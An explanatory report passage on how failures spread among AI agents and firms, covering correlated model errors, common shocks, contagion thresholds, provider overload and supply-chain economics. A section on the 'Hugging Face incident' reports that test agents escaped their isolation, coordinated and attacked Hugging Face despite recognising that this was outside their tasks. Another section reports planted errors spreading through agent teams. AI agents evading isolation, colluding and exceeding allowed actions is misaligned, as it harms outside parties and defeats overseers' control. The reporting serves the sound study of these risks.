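The algorithm is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both firms adopt it. Each then gets $123,600, less than the $124,100 it would have got if both had kept their evaluators.

The general proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as an evaluator. If both firms use it, the firm that chooses second always gets the second name on the list. If that firm used its own evaluator instead, it would get its first choice whenever the evaluator and the algorithm disagreed about the best candidate, so it prefers the evaluator. A near-perfect algorithm would be worth using even if the rival used it too. A break-even accuracy lies between these two levels, where a firm whose rival uses the algorithm is indifferent between the algorithm and its own evaluator.

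Write U_A and U_H for the average value of the first firm's hire when it uses the algorithm or an evaluator. For the second firm, write U_AH when its rival used the algorithm and it uses an evaluator, and likewise U_AA and U_HH. At the break-even accuracy,

U_A + U_AA = U_H + U_AH < U_H + U_HH

The left side is the total value of the two hires when both firms use the algorithm, and the right side is the total when both use evaluators. The inequality holds because a less accurate rival is more likely to leave a good candidate for the other firm to hire. If the algorithm is slightly better than break-even, each firm strictly prefers it, but the total is still lower than if both used evaluators.

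The theorem has two conditions. When two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, a ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. The firm that chooses second must also do better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate. If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that leaves both firms worse off.

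Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, a standard model of ranking errors that was also used to produce the figures in the table, but they don't hold in every model. In the Plackett-Luce model, also standard, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. With 15 candidates and a certain type of random error, a firm can even do better by using the same ranking as its rival.

The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small, about 4% in one with two firms and about 0.2% in one with three. The model also covers only competition for something scarce, such as when two brokers' agents pursue the same truck. It doesn't cover brokers sending invoices to different customers. The theorem is a good reason not to assume that a tool that helps each firm will help all of them together, but it isn't evidence that the losses are large.

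### Whether shared parts produce shared errors

Most firms that use AI run different systems that share parts, such as the training data or the underlying model. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues tested whether shared parts make systems fail the same people. They call this outcome homogenisation and measure it by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. If two lenders each wrongly reject 10% of applicants, and their errors are independent, 1% of applicants should be wrongly rejected by both. If the actual share is 4%, the measure is 4.

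The first experiments tested the effect of sharing data. The researchers trained simple models on German credit records and American census records to predict outcomes such as whether a person had a job or health insurance. The models for different tasks learned either from the same sample of people or from separate samples of the same population. Shared samples generally produced more homogenisation, although the results varied and the difference shrank as the samples grew. Error rates were nearly the same in both setups, so a firm that tested only its own model's accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

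Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects. For images, the researchers built systems to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. They expected the systems built on CLIP, a foundation model, to fail on the same people more often than systems trained from scratch, but the opposite happened. They suggest that the systems trained from scratch all learned the quirks of the celebrity photographs, the only images they were trained on, while CLIP was trained on a much larger set of images.

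For text, homogenisation was highest when developers left the foundation model unchanged and trained only a simple final layer. It was lower, by about the same amount, when they retrained the whole model or changed only 0.08% of its parameters. The share of a model that two systems have in common therefore does not reliably predict how often they fail together.

A firm that sets up an agent by writing instructions doesn't change the model, so this resembles the most homogeneous case. But these experiments used small models from earlier generations, and none acted as agents.

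### How often different models make the same mistake

Separately developed models also make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models on three datasets. Two were public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one from Hugging Face and one from HELM, a Stanford University project. They made the third by having models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

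| Data | Models | Items for each model | Same wrong answer when both erred | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 questions | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 questions | 60% | 33% |
| Résumés | 20 | 1,800 résumé-job pairs | not applicable | not applicable |

For the résumés, the researchers compared the models' ratings with human ratings and found that the differences were also strongly correlated.

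On HELM, when two models of average accuracy both erred, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time if they came from different companies and only slightly more often, about 62%, if they came from the same one. Accuracy made a much bigger difference. Agreement rose by more than 13 percentage points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Hugging Face, the same rise in accuracy increased agreement by 5 points, while sharing a company increased it by about 7 and sharing a base design by about 8.

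A firm looking for a second provider will naturally choose another of the best models, and these results suggest that the second model's errors will tend to resemble the first's. A buyer may also not know that two products are related. On HELM, a model from Google and one from the software company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

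They also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently and at random, only about 0.3% would get no interviews. If all 20 used the same model and job description, 75% would get none. When the firms used a variety of models, the figure was about 20%. Some of the applicants who got no interviews may have been unsuitable, and models that correctly reject the same person are not making a shared error.

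All of this evidence comes from tests in which models answered questions or rated documents. The newest models in the job-market test were from late 2024, and nobody has published a comparable measurement for agents doing long tasks.

### What counts as too much agreement

Models may agree on wrong answers because some questions are hard. Suppose two models each answer 90% of easy questions correctly and 30% of hard ones, and a test has equal numbers of both. Each model gets 40% of the test wrong, so multiplying the two error rates suggests that both will be wrong on 16% of questions. The true figure is 25%, even if the models have nothing in common, because both do badly on the hard half.

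In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) re-examined the HELM and Hugging Face data. Garg had worked on the earlier measurement of correlated errors, and Raghavan on the hiring model. They used a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, and applied it to every answer choice to account for unusually tempting wrong answers. The excess correlation shrank substantially, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

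This correction can also hide a real monoculture, because it estimates how hard each question is from the models' own answers. If every model fails a question because all of them learned the same falsehood, the correction treats the question as hard. When the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess correlation. The correlation appeared as they added other companies' models, some of which could answer questions that OpenAI's could not.

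Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture remains among the Hugging Face models, because those models group more closely by developer and model family than by skill. They leave the question open for HELM. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any correlation, so researchers have to justify their baseline before they look at the result.

For a firm worried about simultaneous failure, the uncorrected figure is often more useful. If ten brokers' agents all misread the same unusual delivery date, the trucks arrive on the wrong day whether the agents share a flaw or the date was hard to read. The cause matters when the brokers look for a remedy. A different model may read the date correctly if the agents share a flaw, but if the date is hard for every model, the brokers need an employee to check it, which helps only if employees find it easier to read.

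### Why a common shock does not average out

Insurers can cover house fires because most houses don't burn in the same year. The more houses an insurer covers, the closer its average loss comes to the expected loss. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by researchers at the US Federal Reserve, shows that this protection fails when many agents are exposed to a common shock.

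Risk here means expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. The level τ sets the share of cases that count as the worst. With τ = 0.95, that share is 5%, so for 100 equally likely days, expected shortfall is the average loss on the five worst.

In their model, agent k loses

L_k = a_k J + ξ_k

The common shock J equals M with probability p and zero otherwise. The exposures a_k differ from agent to agent, but their average approaches 1 as the number of agents grows. The agents' own losses, ξ_k, are independent of the shock and of one another, and they share a distribution with mean μ and finite variance.

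As more agents join, high and low losses offset each other, and the average loss apart from the shock tends to μ. The shock doesn't average out, because it hits all the exposed agents at once. The average total loss per agent therefore tends to M + μ with probability p and to μ otherwise.

Expected shortfall looks only at the worst share of cases, 1 − τ. If p is no larger than this, every case with a shock falls within it, and these cases make up a fraction p/(1 − τ) of it. Expected shortfall therefore tends to

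Mp/(1 − τ) + μ

The expected loss is only Mp + μ. The condition on p is needed because if the probability of a shock were above 1 − τ, all the worst cases would contain a shock, and expected shortfall would be M + μ.

With M = 100, p = 0.01, τ = 0.95 and μ = 0, the expected loss is 1. A shock occurs in 1% of cases, which is a fifth of the worst 5%, so expected shortfall is a fifth of 100, or 20. The next table compares this with firms that each have an independent 1% chance of losing 100.

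| Number of firms | Expected shortfall, independent failures | Expected shortfall, one common shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 10.9 | 20 |
| 100 | 3.4 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 | 20 |
| No limit | 1 | 20 |

All these values are illustrative, as are those in the paper. Nagaraj and Lee use a 3% chance of a shock in their example and get an expected shortfall of 0.75, compared with an expected loss of 0.18. They say the main unsolved problem is estimating the values from real deployments. The mathematics closely follows a long-established model of bank loans exposed to the same recession. It is sound, but it assumes a common shock, so it can't show how often a foundation model will produce one.

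### What several providers would change

The usual remedy is to spread firms across several providers. Suppose the firms in the same example divide equally among providers that each have an independent 1% chance of failing. With two providers, all the firms fail together much less often. But expected shortfall at the 95% level stays at 20, even with five providers, because failures become smaller but more frequent and all of them still fall within the worst 5% of days.

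The benefit of extra providers appears when τ is 0.99, which counts only the worst 1% of days. Expected shortfall is then 100 with one provider, about 50 with two and about 22 with five. If half of each provider's risk comes from a cause common to all five, expected shortfall with five providers rises to about 60. A regulator could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the value of extra providers, depending on how extreme a day it considers and how much risk the providers share.

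Providers' outages are more likely to be independent than their models' wrong answers. Two providers in separate data centres will rarely lose power at the same time, but their models may well misread the same document. Measurements of agreement between models count identical answers, not losses, so they can't be used to work out what fraction of providers' risk is shared. They do make it unwise to assume that none of it is.

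According to Nagaraj and Lee, agents with no common parts can still do badly together if they rely on one another more in bad times. This effect is separate from the chains of contagion that they also study. In their example, each agent has an average loss of 0.15 of its own and also takes on part of the other agents' average loss. In normal times that part is 10%, which raises the average loss to 0.15/0.9, or about 0.17. In bad times it is 60%, which raises the average loss to 0.15/0.4, or about 0.38. The agents therefore do worse at the same time, even though every provider is different. Nagaraj and Lee conjecture that agents rely on one another more under stress, but no experiment has tested this.

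### What one set of data can recover

Developers could deliberately try to build models that make different mistakes. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study how far this is possible with a single set of training data, using models that answer yes or no. They try to reduce the chance that several accurate models all get the same case wrong. How much they can reduce it depends on why the models err.

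Some errors come from chance events in training, such as the random numbers that a model starts with. Training again on the same data with new random numbers can then help. Let q be the probability that one training run gets a particular case wrong. Let ρ be a limit on how often the answer changes when the developer keeps the random numbers and replaces the data with a new sample. If q is below one half, the probability that k runs all get the case wrong is at most

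(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

This holds for a sample of data with probability at least 1 − √ρ. If q is 5% and ρ is 1%, the limit is 0.2ᵏ, or 0.8% for three runs, and it holds for at least 90% of samples. Three models trained on separate data would have a much lower joint error rate of 0.05³, or about 0.01%.

Other errors happen because the data lack the necessary information, and retraining on the same data does not fix them. Suppose one load in 1,000 carries live animals, and nothing in the records of other loads explains how to book it. A random sample of 1,000 past bookings has a 37% chance of containing no such load, and a sample of 5,000 has a 0.7% chance. If the sample contains none, every model trained on it will lack the same information, however many the developer trains. More generally, Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case, the amount of data must grow in proportion to log(1/γ) to bring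 the probability of joint failure down to γ. They warn that running many models gives "false security" unless independent data support them.

Two models trained on separate halves of the data fail together less often than a single model trained on all of it and used twice, under certain conditions, including that one of the rules the models can learn is perfect. Each of the two models is less accurate than the single model, so a provider competing on accuracy has little reason to split the data.

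These results concern simple classifiers, and the researchers leave models that share pretrained parts for future work. But the distinction between random errors and missing information probably applies to foundation models too. Providers train their models on much of the same public text, so a fact missing from that text is likely to be missing from several of the models. A freight broker's private records may contain the fact, so they are valuable for testing a backup.

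The broker could run both providers' models on 1,000 past bookings whose right result it knows. If each model gets 40 wrong and the errors are independent, they should share one or two. If they share 20, the second model would have missed half of the first one's mistakes. Kim and colleagues recommend that organisations that publish model rankings also track this overlap, since they already have the answers. The broker's own test is closer to its work, but it can't show how either model would handle a kind of load the broker has never booked.

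## How a failure passes from one agent or provider to the next

In the freight example, the wrong pickup date reached a carrier whose agent ran on a different provider's model, so a failure can pass between firms that share no system. Failures can spread in three ways: an agent can accept another agent's wrong output, a faulty component can spread through shared tools or code libraries, and work from a failed service can overload the services that replace it.

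An agent that accepts a wrong date can do its own job correctly and still spread the damage. For example, a warehouse's agent may book a loading crew for the wrong day, and a broker's billing agent may later charge the shipper for a wasted trip. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Spark to Fire* that agents also reword a claim as they pass it on, which makes it hard to trace the final mistake to its origin.

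A faulty component can spread just as far. A coding agent at a software company might write a date converter that misreads European dates. The company publishes it in a code library, other companies' agents build the library into their tools, and further companies build on those tools. This is contagion when each new release carries the fault to another group of users, rather than a common shock in which every firm installs the faulty version at once. Correcting the original library then helps a firm only after every product between it and the library has updated.

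### When a failure keeps spreading

Nagaraj and Lee prove a theorem about contagion that fits both wrong outputs and faulty components. Their agents form a large network with links placed at random. Each agent has c links on average, and a failed agent passes its failure along each link with probability q. The branching ratio, which is the average number of further failures that one failure causes directly, is

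β = cq

If the booking agent's output goes to five other agents, and each accepts a wrong date one time in ten, then β, the average number of further failures each failure causes, is 0.5. Those failures cause another 0.25 on average, and so on. The average total, including the first failure, is 1 + β + β² + …, or 1/(1 − β), which is 2 when β is 0.5 and 10 when β is 0.9. These totals don't depend on the number of agents in the network, so the outbreak affects only a tiny share of a large network.

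If the agents accept a wrong date three times in ten, β is 1.5, and the tenth round alone would cause about 58 new failures. Growth slows only when the failure keeps reaching agents that have already failed.

The share S that eventually fails depends on how many agents escape. An agent has, on average, β links that would pass a failure on, and a share S of them lead to an agent that fails. The failure therefore reaches it βS times on average. When such events happen at random, the chance that none happens is e^(−βS). This must equal the share that escapes, 1 − S, so

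S = 1 − e^(−βS)

For β of 1 or less, the only solution is zero.

| β | Share of agents a large outbreak reaches |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | No large outbreak |
| 1.1 | 18% |
| 1.5 | 58% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 94% |

S is also the chance that a single failure at a random agent starts a large outbreak. At β = 1.5, about 42% of failures die out early, so a firm could see one or two die out and wrongly conclude that its agents were safe.

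### Isolated segments

Dividing the agents into m equal segments with no links between them limits an outbreak from one starting point to S/m of the total. With β = 2 and ten segments, the outbreak reaches about 8% of the agents instead of 80%.

This formula assumes that agents replace the links they lose with new ones inside their own segment. If they don't replace them, a random network loses nine links in ten, β falls from 2 to 0.2, and no large outbreak can start. Real segments would probably fall between these two cases, because a broker still has to deal with carriers.

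Nagaraj and Lee stress that the limit applies to each starting point separately. An attacker who starts in all ten segments at once can still reach 80% of the agents. A faulty model update that reaches every segment would also remove the protection.

Nagaraj and Lee also distinguish technical links, such as shared tools, from messages in which one agent persuades another. Under certain conditions, their branching ratios add up. Suppose technical faults have a ratio of 0.7 and persuasion 0.6. A firm that measured only one of them would expect outbreaks to die out, but the combined ratio is 1.3, and an outbreak could reach 42% of the agents. If persuasion alone has a ratio above 1, separating the agents' software no longer caps the spread.

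### Where the random network misleads

In a random network, most agents have a similar number of links, but business networks often have hubs. Suppose 990 agents have two links each and ten agents, perhaps at large freight exchanges, have 102 each. The average is three links, so if each link passes on a failure one time in ten, cq is 0.3. But about a third of all links lead to one of the ten hubs, and a failed hub can pass the failure along 101 other links. With the standard correction for unequal networks, the branching ratio is 3.5.

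The theorem also assumes that each link passes on a failure independently. Suppose agents have three links on average and accept 30% of wrong claims, so β is 0.9. If they all run on one model, they may all accept the same 30% of wrong claims. The other 70% then do not spread, but each accepted claim can reach 94% of the network. A monoculture can therefore make contagion worse, as well as exposing firms to a common shock.

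Simple facts about a network's shape may predict little about how much one agent affects the group. *ValueFlow* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers changed one agent's values and measured the effect on the group's final output. They tried to predict that effect from how many final outputs the agent could reach and how many agents sent it messages. The correlation was 0.67 in a mesh, where agents talk directly to one another, but −0.23 in a star, where everything goes through a central agent. About 88% of the variation remained unexplained.

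### Experiments with teams of agents

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, came close to measuring β = cq directly. They asked six copies of grok-4.3 a set of 36 invented questions, each with two possible answers, and made one copy report the wrong answer. Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability between 74% and 90%, and the false report had a stated reliability of 80%. A third of the agents that heard the false report adopted it, however many links there were.

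| Links per agent | Average number of direct adoptions | Share of the other five agents that ever adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 33% |

The last column covers only the 12 questions on which the researchers let the claim spread until it stopped.

In a large random network, a branching ratio of 1.67 would let the claim reach about 68% of agents. Here it reached half that share, because the agents followed the stated reliabilities exactly. The two agents whose sources were less than 80% reliable believed the false report, the one whose source was exactly 80% reliable was unsure, and the three with better sources rejected it. The claim stopped spreading after it reached the first two because no other agent would believe it. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that this tests whether a model follows instructions and doesn't estimate how often agents believe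 mistakes that arise naturally.

In their theory, a firm can't simply remove most of the links, because agents with more links can compare more answers. In one example, each agent's information is right 65% of the time, and an agent needs 16 others to reach 90% accuracy by majority vote. If links pass on errors too easily, no network can reach 90% accuracy and keep the branching ratio below 1. But adding links does not raise the ratio if each agent divides a fixed amount of influence among its listeners.

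Xie and colleagues tested six popular software frameworks for building teams of agents. They planted one error, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, in the first agent's standing instructions. In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on it, even in teams with a reviewer. The researchers estimated that an agent had a 37% to 92% chance of passing the error to another agent in a single round, depending on the network's shape. Even at 37%, an agent that sends its output to three others would pass the error to more than one of them on average, which puts β above 1.

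In two frameworks where a central agent directs the others, an error that began with the central agent reached the whole team. When the error began with another agent, the infection rate was 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other.

This design probably overstates how far an ordinary mistake would spread, because agents treat their standing instructions as authoritative. In another test, the researchers put a plain false claim into the messages between agents, and it usually reached the final result in fewer than one run in eight.

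A separate checking system worked better than a reviewer on the team. A reviewer who reads only the team's own record may find that everything agrees with the false notice. Xie and colleagues built a system that splits each message into claims and compares them with facts it has already confirmed. It blocks claims that contradict those facts and can look for outside evidence on doubtful ones. This kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. Intervening early also helped. An intervention at the second step left one round of contaminated work, while an intervention at the sixth left an average of 3.9 rounds.

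Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. In their measure, errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and nobody checked their results before combining them, but 4.4-fold when a central agent checked them first. The measure comes from records of the agents' work, so it doesn't mean 17 times as many wrong final answers. Because the separate agents exchanged no messages, this is better evidence that checking limits errors than that errors spread from one agent to another. Compared with a single agent, teams' results ranged from 81% better on a financial task to 70% worse on a planning task.

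Mixing different models may not stop the spread. Nagaraj and Lee expect it to lower q, because a fault that affects one model may not affect another. *Contagion Networks* (2026) reports on agents that judge one another's answers and pick up one another's preferences for a style of answer. Three copies of a DeepSeek model weakened these preferences when they worked in a chain, but amplified them when every agent judged every other. In a wider analysis, chains of a single model stayed below the threshold in all 36 combinations of settings, while groups of different models exceeded it in all 36. These preferences are not errors, but the result is a reason to test a mixed group before relying on it.

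All these teams were small, and in most of the tests the researchers introduced the error. For larger systems, Darius and colleagues offer only a scenario, in which trading agents on an electricity network follow one another and make prices unstable.

### The Hugging Face incident

A much larger case happened by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models using tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, although agents recognised that this was outside their assigned tasks.

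More than 50 agents joined a messaging channel within a few hours of its first message. This is strong evidence that behaviour can spread within a fleet, a group of agents that one organisation runs. METR found that by working together, the agents reached some goals that none could have reached alone.

The 700 participants were about 58% of the 1,200 agents on the channel, which matches the theorem's share for β = 1.5 only by coincidence. The 1,200 include only agents that found the channel, and the participants were at most a few percent of all agents launched. OpenAI also started new groups of agents while the channel was active, so some of the channel's growth came from new arrivals. Many of the agents already had the same reason to cheat before they read any message, because flaws in the test had left them with tasks that nobody could complete. The incident therefore combined a common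 cause with contagion, and the totals don't show how much each contributed.

METR's account also has gaps. Its investigators lacked a small part of the communications, and they had so many records that they relied on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis.

The setting was also very different from ordinary business. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran with reduced safeguards, and the main one was a research model available only inside the company. A freight broker would normally use a released model with its safeguards on, and its agents and the carrier's would work for different owners. The incident therefore can't show how often agents in commerce would copy one another's bad behaviour. The rate might not be lower, since the broker's agents exchange messages with other firms all day. The incident does show that isolation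 can fail, which matters because the S/m limit holds only if no link remains between segments.

### When a failed provider's work moves to its rivals

An overload can spread without any false message or faulty code. In a hypothetical example, four providers each handle 100 units of work and have capacity for 120. One fails, and its customers split evenly among the other three, raising the load on each to about 133 units. If overload stops a provider completely, all three fail too, even though together they had room for 60 of the 100 units that moved.

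The branching ratio assumes that each failure has a fixed chance of causing another, so it poorly describes this case, in which nobody else fails at 119 units and everybody else fails at 121.

If one of n equal providers fails, each of the others needs spare capacity equal to 1/(n − 1) of its normal load to absorb the work. That is 50% with three providers and 33% with four, and 20% is enough only with six or more. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, cites an estimate that three providers account for over 80% of deployments, so the real market may be closer to the three-provider case. Unequal shares make the problem worse. If one provider has 40% of the work and three have 20% each, losing the largest raises the load on each of the others by two-thirds.

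Keeping 33% spare capacity means leaving a quarter of the machines idle, and refusing traffic costs much less. If each of the three remaining providers accepts 120 units and turns away the rest, customers still get 360 of the 400 units they want, or 90%. But a provider that has to refuse someone will probably favour its regular customers, so the broker's backup contract may be worth little unless it reserves capacity.

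A backup that protects one firm can endanger the others if every firm has one. In the example, the three providers stay within their limits as long as no more than 60% of the failed provider's work moves to them. If more than that moves and they accept all of it, all three fail.

Automatic retries add to the load. Software often resends a failed request within seconds, whereas a clerk might wait an hour before trying again. If the providers receive 400 units of requests and refuse 40, and each refused unit is resent twice, the total rises to 480. Refusing a request also takes some computing. Engineers can reduce the extra load by making programs wait longer after each successive refusal.

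A real service might slow down under overload instead of stopping, and many customers couldn't move all their work at once. Switching providers requires rewriting instructions and testing new agents, which makes it hard for the broker to leave its provider but also protects the other providers from a sudden rush. Software that automatically switches between providers removes that protection.

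## How a failure passes through sectors and supply chains

A supermarket that uses no AI agents can still run short of food if a freight broker's agents stop working. Economists model this kind of spread with production networks, the webs of purchases through which one sector's output becomes another's input. They developed these models to explain the economic effects of events such as oil shocks and earthquakes, so applying them to AI agents involves some guesswork.

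### A three-sector economy

The table describes an invented economy, with annual sales in billions of dollars.

| Seller | To food makers | To supermarkets | To households | Total sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freight companies | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Food makers | 0 | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Supermarkets | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 |

GDP is $100 billion, the amount that households buy. The other $55 billion of sales are inputs that food makers and supermarkets use up.

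Suppose a fault in booking agents makes the freight companies 10% less productive, so the same trucks and drivers deliver 10% less. If buyers can adjust, the fault affects them through higher prices. Freight costs about 10% more. Food makers spend $3 of every $70 of sales on freight, so their prices rise by 0.43%. Supermarkets' prices rise by 0.25% because of their own freight bills and by another 0.27% because food costs them more. Households pay 0.5% more, so the same income buys 0.5% less.

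Now suppose that no firm can maintain its output with less freight. Food makers deliver 10% less, supermarkets have 10% less to sell, and households get 10% less of everything. The same fault now costs twenty times as much. Real economies fall between these extremes, depending on how easily firms can do without the missing input.

### Hulten's theorem

The economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that anyone can get the 0.5% figure without tracing prices through the network:

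change in GDP ≈ (sector's sales ÷ GDP) × change in the sector's productivity

For freight, this is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%. The theorem assumes an efficient economy, in which prices reflect what each product is worth to its buyers. It is also a first-order result, so it is reliable only for small shocks. The weights add up to more than 100% because each stage of production uses the output of earlier ones. Here they total 155%, so a 1% fall in productivity in all three sectors would reduce GDP by about 1.55%.

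Taken literally, the theorem implies that the shape of the network doesn't matter, because a sector's sales are enough to predict the effect of a shock to it. Baqaee and Farhi (2019) challenge this in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* by comparing Walmart with electricity. Each has sales of about 4% of US GDP, so the theorem implies that a large loss of either would have the same effect. But shoppers can go to another store, while most firms have no substitute for electricity. The price of electricity measures what one more unit is worth when supply is plentiful. As supply shrinks, users give up the least valuable uses first, so each further unit lost does more damage.

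### Inputs that are hard to replace

Baqaee and Farhi's model includes a simple case in which each input has a fixed supply and workers can't move to produce more of the scarce one. If an input has a share w of GDP, an elasticity of substitution σ with everything else, and a fraction a of its normal supply, output relative to normal is

Y = [(1 − w) + w × a^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

For an input with a 0.5% share and an elasticity of 0.5, this becomes

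Y = 1/(0.995 + 0.005/a)

The table shows how much output falls while the shortage lasts. The first-order column applies Hulten's theorem in its logarithmic form, 0.005 × ln a. The share and the elasticities are illustrative. The lowest elasticity, 0.25, is what Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimated between AI output and human effort in software, and it may not hold for the whole economy.

| Input still available | First-order prediction | Elasticity 2 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.25 |
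|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 50% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 4.3% | 45% |
| 1% | 2.3% | 0.9% | 33% | 94% |

The elasticity hardly matters for a small shock, but for a nearly complete loss it determines whether the result is a minor disruption or the collapse of production. The formula leaves out emergency measures, such as putting clerks back on the telephone, so the bottom right of the table isn't a forecast. The losses also last only as long as the shortage, so a 33% fall in output for one day is about 0.09% of a year's production.

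Which column applies to agents depends partly on how many providers fail. Baqaee and Farhi note that firms within a sector can usually replace one another, but one sector's products tend to be hard to replace with another's. If one provider stops and its rivals have spare capacity, the column for an elasticity of 2 may be a close match. If every provider's agents fail together, the columns on the right fit better.

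Baqaee and Farhi also estimate the effect of the oil shocks of the 1970s. Crude oil rose from 1.8% of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6% in 1979 as its price soared. They estimate that oil production fell 13% relative to its trend. Hulten's theorem gives a loss of 0.23% of world output using oil's 1972 share. Using the average of the 1972 and 1979 shares gives 0.61%, almost three times as much. They concede that the 13% is debatable, but the ratio between the two results doesn't depend on it.

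Oil's share of GDP rose because oil became scarce, and an input's share can likewise fall when the input becomes abundant. With an elasticity of 0.5 in the formula, a tenfold increase in the supply of agents reduces their share of GDP from 0.5% to 0.05%. Falling prices could therefore make agents look less important in economic statistics even as firms rely on them more.

### When shocks do not average out

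Shocks to individual sectors should average out in an economy with many sectors, much as house fires do across an insurer's policies. Suppose an economy has 100 equal sectors, with independent productivity shocks that each have a standard deviation of 10%. The standard deviation of GDP is then 1%. With 10,000 equal sectors, it is only 0.1%.

Daron Acemoglu, Vasco Carvalho and colleagues showed in 2012 that this reasoning fails when a few sectors supply many of the others. Baqaee and Farhi explain that these central suppliers have larger weights, so shocks to small firms don't cancel out shocks to the suppliers. With the same 10% shocks, a supplier with a weight of 20% gives GDP a standard deviation of at least 2%, however many small sectors there are.

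A large AI provider looks like such a supplier, since it can have customers in every sector. But the 2012 model assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, which makes Hulten's theorem accurate for shocks of any size. In that model, the failure of a provider with sales of 0.5% of GDP would therefore have little effect on total output. The case for worrying about a provider of that size depends much more on how hard its agents are to replace than on how many customers it has.

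### Abrupt collapse in supply networks

Production can also depend on getting a particular part from a particular firm. Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2022), in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, model firms that each need m customised inputs and have n possible suppliers for each one. A link to a supplier works with probability x, for example because the order arrives on time and the supplier has understood it. If each supplier can produce with probability r, the chance that the firm can produce is

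(1 − (1 − xr)ⁿ)ᵐ

Here xr is the chance that a given supplier can produce and deliver. The expression inside the outer bracket is the chance that at least one of an input's n suppliers does so. Raising it to the power m gives the chance that this holds for every input. Each supplier depends on its own suppliers in the same way.

With two inputs and two possible suppliers for each, repeated use of the formula gives these shares of firms able to produce:

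| Steps of customised production | Links work 90% of the time | 85% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| 5 | 97% | 90% | 74% |
| 10 | 97% | 87% | 42% |
| 15 | 97% | 87% | 0.05% |

In very long chains the threshold is 27/32, or about 84.4%. The share of firms that can produce drops from about 79% just above the threshold to almost none just below it.

If firms use AI agents to place and read orders, a faulty update to a widely used model might reduce the reliability of supply links from 85% to 80% throughout a network. Each firm would notice only slightly more trouble with its own suppliers, but long supply chains would stop working. A second supplier for each input is little help if the same update affects the orders to both.

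Firms can pay to make their supply links more reliable, for instance by checking orders or finding more suppliers. Elliott and colleagues prove that for a range of costs, firms deciding separately invest just enough to leave the network at the edge of collapse. A planner who counted the benefits to everyone would never choose that level of investment, because investing slightly more would bring a large gain.

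The collapse happens only if production takes several steps and each step needs more than one customised input. If every firm needs only one such input, output declines smoothly as links get worse. The model also assumes that firms hold no inventories and that each firm either produces or doesn't. These assumptions fit a supply chain for aircraft engines much better than one for canned soup, because a shop can usually find another soup supplier.

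### Evidence from natural disasters

To measure how failures spread, economists need an event that stops some firms for reasons unrelated to their customers. *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks* (Barrot and Sauvagnat, 2016) uses 30 years of major natural disasters in the United States. Public companies there must name any customer that accounts for more than 10% of their sales, which made it possible to compare firms that had a supplier in a disaster area with firms that did not.

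When a disaster struck a supplier, its customers' sales growth fell by an average of 2 to 3 percentage points. Firms that weren't buying from the supplier at the time had no such drop, which makes it unlikely that the disaster had reduced demand everywhere. For each dollar of sales that suppliers lost, customers lost $2.40. Customers' sales did not rebound afterwards, so customers had probably lost these sales rather than postponed them.

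The effect appeared only when the supplier made something specific, such as a differentiated product or one based on its own research and patents. The customer's other suppliers lost sales too, because a firm that lacks one part buys less of the others. An agent that a company has set up around its own systems is more like a specific input than a commodity. But Barrot and Sauvagnat studied physical disasters, and on VoxEU they suggested only that the results plausibly extend to events such as strikes and management turnover.

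Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) traced the effects of the 2011 earthquake in Japan further along the chain. Their data listed the suppliers and customers of about half of all Japanese firms, including many small ones. The four worst-affected prefectures produced only 4.6% of national output. The researchers compared firms linked to the disaster area with firms further away in the network.

| Relation to firms in the disaster area | Fall in sales growth, percentage points |
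|---|---|
| Customers | 3.8 |
| Customers' customers | 2.8 |
| Suppliers | 3.1 |
| Suppliers' suppliers | 2.1 |

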